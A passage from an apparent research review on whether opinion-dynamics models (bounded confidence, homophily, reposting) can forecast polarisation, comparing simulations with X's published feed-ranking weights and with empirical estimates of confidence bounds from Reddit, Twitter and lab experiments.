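The study compares a recommender that selects posts with opinions similar to the user's with one that selects posts by people who share many contacts with the user. It includes 36 simulations for each of 1,024 combinations of settings. It measures polarisation as clustering, by comparing the distances between all pairs of users with those in a random population and a fully clustered one. As in the basic Hegselmann-Krause model, opinions cannot spread beyond their initial range.

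Whether opinions formed clusters before the network segregated depended mainly on how quickly people changed their opinions relative to their links. Two illustrative simulations used random recommendations and a rewiring probability of 0.025. Opinions formed clusters first when μ, which controls how quickly opinions change, was 0.05, but the network segregated first when μ was 0.005.

The recommender mattered most when opinions and links changed at similar rates. Selecting posts by similarity of opinion then made segregation more likely to come first, but it also tended to reduce temporary polarisation in populations that eventually reached consensus. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the average pull on a user at each point of the opinion scale. It was nearly the same for all three types of recommender, including the random one, and depended mainly on how opinions were already distributed.

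A platform might become segregated well before its users' opinions form distinct clusters, so segregation could serve as an early warning. However, the warning would often be false, because in simulations without reposting, populations that segregated first almost always ended in consensus.

The study's single score for the order of events could not provide a forecast either, since it requires data from the whole process, including the end. The score is defined as the area under a curve of segregation plotted against polarisation. A simulation that ends in consensus finishes with almost no polarisation, so its score should be near or below zero, as long as segregation mostly rises. But Zhao and colleagues report many such simulations with scores above their cut-off of 0.6. Their program may not follow the published formula, and anyone reusing the score would need to check.

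They also used only one confidence bound in the main simulations. They chose 0.45 because populations near this value can end in either two camps or consensus. This value is useful for comparing recommenders, but it probably makes the outcome unusually sensitive to small changes.

### An abrupt merger without newcomers

Some of these simulations produced an event that closely resembles an opinion cascade. In one example, μ and the rewiring probability were both 0.05, recommendations were random and nobody reposted. Opinions formed two clusters, and the population had essentially settled after 351 steps. When users instead had a 10% chance of reposting at each step, the two clusters slowly approached each other and then merged abruptly, and the population took 3,254 steps to settle.

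Zhao and colleagues attribute the merger to chains of users between the two clusters. People in the middle of a chain act like the mediators in the basic Hegselmann-Krause model. They gradually draw the clusters within range of each other, so the clusters can merge without anyone new joining.

A rough calculation shows why the last stage would be fast once the clusters come within range of each other. If a tenth of the posts that people see come from the other cluster and μ = 0.05, each cluster moves towards the other by 0.5% of the gap per step. The gap therefore shrinks by about 1% per step and halves in about 69 steps, compared with 3,254 steps for the whole process.

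The mergers also occurred when neither the initial network nor the recommendations used preferential attachment. This is some evidence that sudden mergers do not require hubs, but the model differs from that of Hernandez and colleagues in too many other ways to settle the question.

It is less clear which settings cause a merger. The main text connects mergers to recommendations based on similar opinions, in some populations where people change their minds much faster than they change their links. The supplement instead demonstrates mergers with reposting and with recommendations based on shared contacts. It shows individual simulations as examples and does not report how often mergers happen or how long the clusters appear stable beforehand, both of which a forecaster would need to know.

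The merger also involved the population's two main clusters and ended in consensus, so the sudden change is again the end of a division.

### Reposting can join groups or divide them

Reposting had the opposite effect in other simulations by Zhao and colleagues. Where segregation came first, populations almost always reached consensus without reposting, but with reposting a significant proportion ended in two or more clusters. Users also changed their opinions less on average, though the amount of change varied much more between users. The researchers suggest that reposts create many local points of agreement where groups of slow-moving users get stuck.

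The unfollowing rule may provide a second explanation. Suppose a user at 0 follows someone at 0.3, who reposts an opinion of 0.6. The person at 0.3 is within the bound of 0.45, but the repost is not, so the user may unfollow someone who could still have influenced them. In populations that segregated first, reposting increased the number of such link changes by 34%. Reposting could therefore remove some of the intermediate contacts that allow groups to merge.

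Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2025), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, found a similar effect with a different opinion rule. Each user has a feed with limited memory. An active user either creates a post with a random opinion or takes the post at the top of their feed, then decides whether to publish it. They are more likely to publish it if it is close to their own view. A recommender determines which followers receive the post. These followers adjust their opinions and may unfollow the author and follow a random account instead, especially if they disagree.

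This model has no confidence bound. Opinions again run from −1 to 1, and a reader whose opinion is a distance d from a post moves away from it with probability d/2 and towards it otherwise. Every move has the same size, Δ, so the average movement towards the post is:

Δ × (1 − d/2) − Δ × d/2 = Δ × (1 − d)

Posts less than 1 away therefore attract readers on average, while more distant posts repel them, which allows the spread of opinions to grow.

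In the main comparison, 1,000 users started with opinions spread over the whole scale. Opinions gathered around zero when every post was new, but split users into two densely connected groups with largely opposing opinions when only 10% of posts were new and the rest were reposts, with all other settings unchanged. Oliveira and colleagues attribute the split to reduced variety. With few new posts, a small number of opinions come to dominate people's feeds, and under the rule above those opinions would attract nearby users and repel distant ones.

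However, the recommender in that comparison mostly connects people who disagree, which is nearly the opposite of the usual assumption about engagement-optimised recommenders. At the chosen setting, the chance that a follower receives a post is sin²(πD/2), where D is the difference between the author's and the follower's opinions. The chance is zero if they agree completely, 10% if they are 0.2 apart and 100% if they are 1 apart. The comparison shows that reposting can matter a great deal, but not that it would have the same effect in a feed that favours similar views.

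A further experiment started with two opposed communities of 500 users, with opinions at −1 and 1, and kept all links fixed. If users posted only content within 1 of their own opinion, a greater variety of new posts could end the division. With two of the three recommender settings, the distribution of opinions usually had a single peak once about 30% of posts were new. With the third setting, which the main comparison also used, hardly any posts reached anyone, so the population stayed polarised.

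Oliveira and colleagues also fitted their model to Twitter data from debates about Brexit in 2016 and vaccines in Italy in 2018. They adjusted four settings until the simulated chains of reposts had about the same distribution of sizes as the real ones. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.4 percentage points for Brexit and 1.4 for vaccines, although the model did not reproduce the very largest chains well. The final simulated opinions were bimodal in both cases, with bimodality coefficients of 0.89 for Brexit and 0.62 for vaccines, both above the usual threshold of 0.56.

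This is a step beyond simulations with no data, but it is a weak test of how opinions change because the researchers fitted the sizes of repost chains, not the movement of opinions. Encouragingly, the vaccine result agrees with an earlier measurement of between 0.60 and 0.67 from real data. But the Brexit simulation was more bimodal than the vaccine simulation, even though its best fit had 66% new posts and the best fit for vaccines had only 9%. A high rate of reposting therefore cannot be the only cause of polarisation in this model.

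The fit also combines repost chains from the whole period, so it does not show when opinions changed. As with opinion cascades, matching one simulated step to a length of real time is difficult, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sudden and gradual outcomes

The table separates sharp differences between settings from sudden changes during a single simulation, and includes three models from earlier sections for comparison. In each case of sudden change, the population ends up closer to agreement.

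| Model | Opinion rule | Link rule | Outcome | Sudden or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Deffuant | Newcomers link by popularity and similarity | A minor cluster joins a major one | Sudden over time at moderate homophily, gradual at strong homophily |
| Sîrbu and colleagues | Deffuant, with similar people meeting more often | No network | More clusters, or delayed consensus | Mostly gradual over time |
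| Davidson and Ye | Users move towards items they watch | No links between users | One item goes viral and opinions gather near neutral | Sudden over time in some simulations |
| Veider and colleagues, global rewiring | Copy a contact's binary opinion | Link to anyone who agrees | Two large separate groups | Sharp change between settings, timing within single simulations not reported |
| Veider and colleagues, friend-of-a-friend rewiring | Copy a contact's binary opinion | Link to a friend of a friend who agrees | Many small groups and isolated people | Smooth change between settings, timing within single simulations not reported |
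| Kan and colleagues | Deffuant | Drop distant contacts and favour similar ones | Several clusters, consensus or pseudo-consensus | Often slow over time near the boundary between two camps and consensus |
| Zhao and colleagues, illustrative case without reposting | Hegselmann-Krause type | Replace accounts outside the bound with recommended ones inside it | Two separate clusters | Gradual over time |
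| Zhao and colleagues, same case with reposting | Hegselmann-Krause type | Replace accounts outside the bound with recommended ones inside it | Two clusters merge | Slow approach, then sudden merger |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Attraction to nearby posts, repulsion from distant ones | Replace authors who disagree with random accounts | Two opposed groups when most posts are reposts | Suddenness not tested |

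## What deployed recommender systems connect and amplify

Gargiulo and Gandica motivated the degree-plus-homophily rule partly by comparing it with real recommendations. X, formerly Twitter, is a good test of this comparison because it released much of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2026. In August it added the weights that the live system uses to rank posts, according to the Russian trade-press report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

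### How X fills a feed

X's May documentation (X, 2026) describes the main steps. The quantities below come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the August code.

1. The system loads the user's recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts they follow.
2. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, and others come from a search across the whole platform.
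3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.
4. A neural network predicts how likely this user is to like, reply to, share or report each remaining post, among other actions.
5. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
6. It then adjusts the scores. For example, it multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author.
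7. It selects the top 50 posts, runs safety checks and shows 35.

The platform-wide search in step 2 works much like matrix factorisation, except that one neural network produces the list of numbers for each user and another produces the list for each post. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this "two-tower" design as the current standard, so this part of the system is probably typical of large platforms.

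The table shows some of the weights from August.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to actions that other people have already taken. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, the probability X's model predicts for a report is, on average, less than a thousandth of the probability it predicts for a like. At that ratio, predicted reports subtract less than half as much from a score as predicted likes add.

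### How it suggests accounts

X also places a set of accounts to follow at the sixth position in the feed. The May documentation lists a component that supplies them but does not explain how it chooses them.

Twitter's engineers described an earlier method in *WTF: The Who to Follow Service at Twitter* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013). A random walk along the links around a user first identified a "circle of trust" of about 500 accounts. A second walk moved back and forth between these accounts and the accounts they followed, and the system suggested the accounts that this walk visited most. In the simplest form of such a walk, an account that 100 circle members follow scores five times as high as one that 20 follow.

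This method resembles the degree-plus-homophily rule more than anything in the feed does. Popularity works as a multiplier, and the circle restricts the choice to accounts near the user. But the method counts only followers inside the circle, so a celebrity with no followers there scores zero. "Near" also means close in the network, regardless of the accounts' opinions.

If people mostly follow others who agree with them, a method like this should produce politically uniform networks. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, an audit of Twitter's suggestions during the 2022 US midterm elections. They created automated accounts that first followed either left-wing or right-wing politicians. Some then added accounts that Twitter suggested, while others added accounts endorsed by people they already followed.

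The suggestions led accounts into dense groups whose members often followed each other, which is the structure of an echo chamber. Yet the resulting networks were less politically uniform than those built through endorsements. The suggestions may still have been politically skewed, since the comparison shows only that endorsements were more partisan. People can also ignore suggestions they dislike, whereas automated accounts accept them as programmed. Still, the result suggests that network structure is not reliable evidence of political agreement, so using shared contacts to estimate homophily strength could mislead a modeller.

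### Popularity without a multiplier

X's published formula scores posts using only the reader's predicted actions. The system retrieves engagement counts for candidate posts, but unlike the degree-plus-homophily rule, the formula has no multiplier for popularity.

Popularity can still affect recommendations indirectly. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that models trained on past engagement inherit its imbalances, so posts and creators that attract early attention tend to receive more. Ranking strengthens this effect because a small difference in score can decide whether a post appears near the top or not at all. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the December code, also reports thresholds at a post's first and 32nd likes, each of which opens another route to people who do not follow its author.

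Other parts of the system favour less popular authors. In August, X could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views to around position 15 or 16 if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. According to Mick, the follower limit was 50,000 by December. X also reduces the scores of second and later posts by the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%.

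Engagement on real platforms only partly resembles preferential attachment. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, report that a small fraction of content receives most of the engagement on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. But audience size is not the main reason for this concentration, and pages with few followers can outperform established outlets when their posts are emotional or appeal to group identity.

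This mismatch probably doesn't weaken the theory of opinion cascades much. In the controlled test by Hernandez and colleagues, individual popularity cancelled out of the formula for bridge agents, leaving only the sizes of the two clusters. Cluster size should matter on a platform too, since a larger group usually writes more posts for the recommender to choose from.

### Similar behaviour is not similar opinion

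The homophily term is harder to match, because X's search retrieves posts that fit a user's past behaviour, not their opinions. The two will often coincide, since people tend to like what they agree with. But two people who regularly argue under the same politician's posts may have similar histories even if only one of them supports the politician.

X also uses similarity in the network. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code calculates an overlap score from two people's mutual follows, the accounts they follow that also follow them back. The score is the number of mutual follows they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If Ann and Ben have 60 each and share 20, they have 100 different mutual follows between them, so the score is 20/100, or 0.2. The audit of friend suggestions shows that people who are close in the network do not necessarily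 agree.

None of this gives a value for β, the homophily strength. To find one, a researcher would have to estimate people's opinions separately and then measure how often the system connects people at each opinion distance. The released code is not enough, since the data supplied with it for experiments are synthetic. The measured frequencies might not fit the rule's exponential curve, in which links always become less likely as opinions grow further apart.

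### Links that keep changing

People on X can change their links at any time, unlike the newcomers in the model. The feed encourages new links by giving a predicted follow eight times the weight of a predicted like.

The feed can also show someone posts by an author they have no link to. These temporary connections change far more quickly than follows. X can reuse a set of scored posts for three minutes, after which a refresh triggers a new search. A model of the platform therefore needs at least two layers, one for the network of follows, which changes fairly slowly, and one for the fast-changing set of posts from other authors.

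Recommendations and the follow network affect each other. According to notes on *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment with 4,965 active X users, people keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow. A temporary recommendation can therefore create a lasting link, possibly between people whom the rule used in the simulations would never have connected.

### Reading a post does not change its author

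On X, a person can read someone's posts for years without the author knowing that the reader exists. The two can influence each other if they exchange replies, but reading alone affects only the reader, whereas a meeting in the Deffuant model can change both people's opinions.

This causes a serious problem for bridge agents. In the earlier example, a newcomer and a contact from the minor cluster both moved to 0.74. If the newcomer only reads the contact's post, the contact stays at 0.83 and the minor cluster does not move. The newcomer can draw the cluster towards the mainstream only if the cluster's members read the newcomer's posts.

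Newcomers usually have few followers, so this condition is hard for them to meet. X's boost for small authors might help, though it applies to one post at a time. The August code also raises the weight on likely replies from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and reader follow each other. This makes the two-way contact that cascades require more likely, but mostly between people who already have a relationship.

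One-way influence can also increase the spread of opinions, particularly if widely read authors hold opinions far from the average.

### Three contacts or 35 posts

In the model, opinion cascades occurred when each newcomer made only a few links, typically three. One load of X's feed contains 35 posts, often from many different authors because the ranking penalises repeated authors. Someone who refreshes several times a day could see hundreds of posts.

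Suppose a newcomer's opinion is 0.65, and a tenth of the posts that influence them come from the minor cluster at 0.83 and the rest from the major cluster at 0.5. The chance that the first three posts all come from the major cluster is 0.9³, or 73%. After those three posts, the newcomer's opinion is too far from the minor cluster for that cluster to influence them, as in the earlier fully mixed example. In the simulation, a newcomer with one contact in the minor cluster and two in the major one has only a 30% chance of meeting major-cluster contacts three times in a row.

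Fewer accounts may influence a user than appear on the screen, because people pay more attention to posts near the top and most skim past much of what they see. If someone splits half their attention equally among three accounts and the other half equally among 32 others, they have the equivalent of about 11 equally important sources (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). That is much closer to three than 35 is, but nobody has shown that cascades would survive at 11. Researchers could test this with fairly little computing by varying the number of links in simulations.

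### Engagement through anger

The analogy has a more serious problem than the number of links. An engagement-optimised recommender selects posts that people are likely to react to, including posts that make them angry.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. In this preregistered audit, the engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an opposing group. Users reported that these posts made them feel worse about that group, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

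But a post that attacks the other side may come from the reader's own side, in which case the recommender is still matching people with similar opinions. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news media and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. Such sharing could increase affective polarisation without bringing anyone into contact with an opponent, and a bounded-confidence model would not capture that increase.

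A recommender can also show people posts they disagree with. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this among 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 values, such as humility and tolerance, and installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed.

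Posts from followed accounts generally reflected the participants' values, as homophily would predict, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values. The researchers trace this to replies, which people often write in response to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate effect on later recommendations. In *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East), the researchers report that the amplified content was over four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans.

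The study was observational, so it cannot establish that replies caused the mismatch. It also measured values, which are broader than opinions on a particular subject. Even so, the proposed explanation is consistent with the scoring formula.

An example with invented probabilities shows how an infuriating post can outrank an agreeable one. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking an agreeable post from someone they follow and a 1% chance of replying. With the August weights, the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. An infuriating post from a stranger has a 1% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance that the user marks it "not interested". It scores 0.005 + 0.25 − 0.043 = 0.212, or 0.159 after the discount for posts from strangers.

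The angry post would lose if the chance of "not interested" were 0.3%, because its final score would then be 0.094. The formula therefore rewards anger only when it leads to a reply more often than to a rejection, and small changes in the predicted chance of either can reverse the order.

The weight of replies relative to likes has also changed over time. In code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply had 54 times the weight of a like, according to figures in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. In August 2026 the ratio was 10, or 40 for original posts by mutual follows. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users that angry replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that the boost for friends' posts had reduced it by an order of magnitude. In the same comment, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More,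 Study Finds* (2026), Bier described the boost as fifteenfold, but the code adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which quadruples the weight.

In the example above, if the reader and the agreeable post's author followed each other, the boost would raise the post's score to 0.25 and put it first. Bier's claim of a reduction is therefore plausible, but establishing its size requires an outside audit, and both audits described here predate the change.

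Hostile content does not dominate engagement everywhere. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) reports an analysis of seven platforms in which users tended to engage more with news that matched the platform's dominant political orientation. In an earlier version of their study, Milli and colleagues considered ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see, which reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but risked reinforcing echo chambers.

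Engagement ranking can expose people to opponents more often than their own preferences would. In a bounded-confidence model, the effect depends on how people respond. Under the Deffuant rule, a post outside the reader's confidence bound doesn't change their opinion, but it takes the place of one that might have. If distant views instead repel people, a recommender that learns from their angry replies will keep showing them posts that push them further away. That feedback loop could increase polarisation, measured by the spread of opinions, without any clusters merging.

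### What remains of the rule

The homophily term describes the accounts people choose to follow better than what a recommender shows them. Popularity has some influence on both, but no fixed multiplier represents it in the feed. I don't expect the rest of the simulated linking process to transfer to X without major changes, because people there keep making new links, see far more than three sources and often influence others who don't influence them back.

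A model fitted to the platform would also go out of date quickly. Mick lists four changes to the "not interested" weight between August and early December, which took it from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. If a forecaster had measured how the feed connected people in August, the feed would have been different by December, even if nobody's opinions or tolerance had changed.

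## Whether people online behave as if they had a confidence bound

A forecaster needs to know how people respond to posts as well as which posts reach them. In a bounded-confidence model, the response depends on the confidence bound, ε. Di Marco and colleagues describe a persistent "validation gap" between theoretical models of online behaviour and data. The bound is a good example because it concerns influence, while platforms mostly record contact, such as replies, which can happen daily without changing anyone's mind.

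### The opinions of people's contacts

Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, tested whether people's contacts occupy a limited range of opinion. They used three collections of data, with opinions from 0 to 1 in each:

- Reddit politics covers replies in the r/politics forum over 24 months from May 2018. A neural network trained on pro-Trump and anti-Trump forums scored each post, and a user's opinion is the average score of their posts that month.
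- Twitter COVID-19 covers replies among about 17,000 users who discussed vaccination in Italian in March 2021. A language model rated each tweet from totally against vaccination to totally in favour.
- Twitter contentious topics covers follow links among people who discussed one of six American subjects, such as abortion or gun control. A user's opinion is the average political leaning of the websites they shared.

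For each user with at least two contacts, Luan and colleagues measured the range of opinions (highest minus lowest) among the people the user replied to or followed. If Ann replies to people at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, her range is 0.3. They then replaced each user's contacts with the same number of people drawn at random from the whole population, and measured the ranges again.

The real ranges were moderately narrower than the reshuffled ones, though the two sets overlapped a lot. The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was about 0.63 for Reddit and 0.59 for Twitter COVID-19. If both sets followed bell curves, a real range picked at random would be narrower than a random reshuffled one about two times in three.

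Some of it may not be homophily. The reshuffling preserves how many people each user replies to, but not how many replies each person receives. In the first month on Reddit, 36% of users received no replies, yet the reshuffled network treats them as equally likely contacts. People who post a lot probably attract more replies, and averaging many posts tends to move their scores towards the middle. Real contacts could therefore have less varied opinions than random users even if nobody preferred similar people. Pansanella, Morini and colleagues, who collected the Reddit data, report in *Change my Mind* (2022) that they found almost no sorting of replies by political leaning. Their score was 0.02, where 0 means no sorting and 1 means that people reply only to their own side.

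A second comparison kept the width of each user's range but moved it to a random part of the opinion scale. On Reddit, 55% to 58% of users were closer on average to their real contacts than to the reshuffled ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For follow links, the figure was generally above 60%. Luan and colleagues also compared each user's most distant contact with its reshuffled equivalent. The real contact was closer for over 70% of users in the follow data and for 56% to 60% on Reddit. Users on each political side mostly followed people on the same side, which the popularity of centrist accounts cannot explain.

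Luan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to tie strength, since following someone is a lasting choice and a reply may be a one-off argument. This explanation is plausible, but the follow data also cover more divisive subjects and use a different measure of opinion. A fair test would compare replies and follows among the same users on the same subject.

In the reply data, users with extreme opinions also appeared more tolerant in one direction than the other. Their contacts extended mainly towards the local mainstream, which was near 0.55 on Reddit and 0.3, on the sceptical side, in the vaccination debate. Much of this asymmetry arises because someone at 0.05 has hardly anyone on one side of them, and the reshuffled networks showed a similar pattern. But users on the far right of the Reddit scale interacted with moderates even more than the reshuffling predicted. If these contacts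 also influenced their opinions, a model with the same bound in both directions would be wrong, and fringe users would be easier to draw towards the mainstream than further away from it.

### Turning a range into a rough bound

The Reddit data allow a rough illustration. The opinion scale runs from 0 to 1, as in the standard model, so it needs no conversion. The median range in May 2018 was 0.33. This is a full width, from the lowest contact to the highest, whereas ε is the reach on one side. Halving it gives an ε of about 0.165. The rule for a fully mixed Deffuant population then predicts:

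1 / (2 × 0.165) = 3.03, or three major clusters

The table repeats the calculation for other data from the study. The average number of contacts is for users with at least two.

| Data | Link | Average contacts | Median range | Rough ε | Predicted clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit politics, May 2018 | Reply | 15 | 0.33 | 0.165 | 3 |
| Twitter COVID-19 | Reply | 3 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 5 |
| Twitter, second 2020 presidential debate | Follow | 23 | 0.29 | 0.145 | 3 |
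| Twitter, abortion | Follow | 26 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1 |

These numbers are not a calibration. The Reddit and COVID-19 opinions each had one main peak, not three or five, while the debate data had two. The calculation therefore fails to reproduce even the present state of these populations. This doesn't refute the model, because the rule describes where a fixed, fully mixed population ends up after starting from a uniform spread of opinions. The result is also fragile, since the median on Reddit was 0.34 in July 2018, which gives two clusters instead of three.

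The range depends heavily on how active someone is. If opinions were uniformly distributed and people chose contacts at random, the average range would be (n − 1)/(n + 1) for n contacts. That is 0.33 for two contacts and 0.82 for ten, even if everyone is equally tolerant. This helps explain why the follow data have some of the widest ranges despite showing the strongest homophily.

A more basic problem is that at least 40% of the Reddit users had an opinion outside the range of their contacts' opinions. Suppose Ben is at 0.2 and replies to people at 0.4 and 0.7. His contacts' opinions span 0.3, so the calculation would give him a bound of 0.15, but both contacts are further from him than that. He may be replying to them because he disagrees. Luan and colleagues accept that replies can be hostile and that recommendation algorithms also affect who meets whom. They make no claim about how opinions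 change.

The data give only limited support to the exponential curve in the degree-plus-homophily rule. For 75% to 87% of users, the number of contacts tended to fall as opinion distance grew, but it fell at every step for only 3% to 9% of them, depending on the dataset. Requiring a fall at every step is a harsh test, since someone with 15 contacts spread over several bands of opinion would often fail it by chance even if the underlying probabilities declined smoothly.

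### Inferring a bound from changes of opinion

Pansanella and colleagues had already tried a more direct approach, using month-to-month changes in Reddit users' opinions. They assumed that people follow a version of the Deffuant rule, then looked for the bound that best explained each user's change.

Suppose Cara's opinion is 0.50 and she interacts with people at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90. The method averages her opinion with each contact's in turn, starting with the closest, which gives 0.525, then 0.588, then 0.744. If her actual opinion next month is 0.60, the second prediction is the best, so her estimated bound is the distance from her original opinion to the second contact's, 0.15.

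Most estimates were below 0.2, although some were close to 1. Pansanella and colleagues interpret the low values as closed-mindedness, but the method cannot test whether people have a bound. If Cara instead moved to 0.42, away from everyone she talked to, the best prediction would be 0.525 and her estimated bound would be 0.05. The published procedure does not allow for the possibility that nobody influenced her. People who ignore their contacts will therefore often appear to have a narrow bound.

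Measurement error makes this worse. The classifier was right about 83% of the time in validation. Each month, between 30% and 40% of users moved between the Democrat, neutral and Republican categories. Few people change their politics that often, so much of this movement is probably noise. Luan and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, say it found only limited support for bounded-confidence updating.

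### What even ideal data would leave uncertain

Better measurement would not solve everything. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, generated artificial data from the Deffuant model and tried to recover the settings they had used. They had better data than any platform researcher has, because they knew everyone's starting opinion, who met whom, and which meetings changed opinions.

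They replaced the sharp cut-off with a steep curve, so that every outcome has some probability:

chance of influence = 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(ε − distance)))

The number ρ sets the steepness, and a very large ρ restores the original model. They then used maximum likelihood, which selects the settings that make the observed outcomes most probable. The estimate of ε is the value at which the expected number of successful meetings equals the actual number. For example, if two pairs meet at distances of 0.2 and 0.4 and one meeting succeeds, the estimate is 0.3, because the two probabilities of success then add up to one.

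With few meetings, this estimate is slightly biased. It tends to be too high when the true bound is wide and too low when it is narrow. As the number of meetings grows, the bias shrinks and the estimate approaches the true value. In one set of simulations, the random error was about a hundred times larger than the bias.

The convergence rate, μ, which sets how far people move in a successful meeting, is harder to recover. The estimates were about 10% to 15% too high, and more data did not remove the error. Borile and colleagues suggest this happens because only successful meetings provide information about μ. Successful meetings are more common when opinions have already moved close together, which a high μ would also produce. When the researchers estimated both settings at once, in some cases several combinations fitted the data almost equally well.

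A modest error in ε can have a disproportionate effect on predictions of when a minor cluster will merge. In the controlled test by Hernandez and colleagues, the clusters were 0.33 apart and the bound was 0.3. An estimate of 0.34 would imply that the clusters were always within range of each other. An estimate of 0.26 would keep them out of range but narrow the band of newcomers who can influence both, reducing the predicted share of these bridge agents among arrivals from 8.6% to 6.5% at β = 15. The rough Reddit bound varied by a similar percentage from month to month.

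The bound is also hard to estimate while opinions are stable before a merger. Under the original rule, a successful meeting shows only that ε is greater than the distance between two people, and a failed meeting shows only that it is not. When most conversations take place inside clusters whose members already agree, they provide almost no information about the bound, and the useful data come from the few people between the clusters. A forecaster could therefore collect millions of conversations from two stable groups and still not know how close they were to merging.

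An error in μ affects the timing more directly. If the drift between clusters is proportional to μ, an estimate 10% to 15% too high would predict the merger 9% to 13% too early. That error is small compared with the effect of chance. In the controlled test at β = 15, an average of about 3.4 bridge agents in range of both clusters would arrive by time 40. If arrivals are independent, roughly one simulation in seven would have at most one by then, and roughly one in seven would have six or more. So even perfect estimates could predict the merger only to within a wide window.

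### How influence changes with distance

Experiments can show influence more directly, because researchers control which opinion a participant sees and measure the response. Under the Deffuant rule, the response should grow with the gap between the two opinions up to the confidence bound, then drop to zero.

Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, compared this pattern with several others in 15 sets of data from experiments, the US Congress, social media and a prediction market. Each pattern is a curve, k, in the same general rule:

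movement = λ × k(distance) × gap

The number λ sets the overall strength of influence. In the linear version k is always 1, so people move the same fraction of the gap however wide it is. With λ = 0.4, someone 0.1 away moves 0.04 and someone 0.5 away moves 0.2. The other versions had a sharp cut-off, a smooth cut-off, attraction that turned into repulsion at a distance, or a flexible curve that could take almost any shape. The researchers judged each version by how well it predicted people whose data they had left out of the fitting.

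The sharp cut-off fitted best in only one of the 15. This was a game in which groups of six estimated the number of objects in a picture and then saw each other's answers. The fitted cut-off was 200 objects on a scale of 500. A player may dismiss a guess that far away as a mistake, which is not much like rejecting a political view. When one of the other standard curves fitted best, it was almost always nearly linear over the distances people encountered.

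The flexible curve did better than the linear one in nine of the 14 sets where influence was detectable, so a constant fraction does not fully explain the results either. In the House and the Senate, influence seemed to weaken with distance, much as it would under a soft confidence bound. But this evidence comes from voting records and shared sponsorship of bills, where Thompson and colleagues could not separate influence from politicians choosing to work with those already moving in the same direction.

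An experiment by Adams and others gives the clearest evidence of how people respond to distant views. Participants had to locate a hidden dot. They saw a reliable hint, then a second hint with a signal showing how often it was right, before giving their own answer. The table shows how far the typical participant moved towards the second hint, as a percentage of the gap between the hints. Distances are fractions of the largest in the experiment.

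| Reliability of the second hint | 0.1 away | 0.3 away | 0.6 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 53% | 35% |
| 50% | 30% | 11% | 7% |
| 20% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

When the hint was reliable, the fraction of the way people moved towards it fell gradually with distance, and there was no distance at which they ignored it. They still moved about four times as far in total towards a hint 0.6 away as towards one 0.1 away. Reliability mattered much more than distance, so a forecaster who knew only the distance between two opinions would miss most of what determined the response.

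Thompson and colleagues found that much of the decline came from people ignoring distant hints. For the reliable hints, their calculations imply that the share of people who responded fell from 95% at the shortest distance to 56% at a distance of 0.6, while those who responded moved about the same fraction of the way towards the hint at both distances. This decline is closer to the gradual curve that Borile and colleagues used than to a fixed bound, but it is much less steep than their curve.

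The comparison across all 15 sets is less decisive than it looks, because Thompson and colleagues removed every case in which someone's answer did not change. Under bounded confidence, people are expected to keep their answers when the other opinion is beyond the bound. In experiments on political and social issues by Takács and others, this removed between 56% and 61% of the answers, so a cut-off could be partly hidden in those data. The dot experiment does not have this problem, since everyone's answer changed at least slightly, but finding a dot involves no political loyalty.

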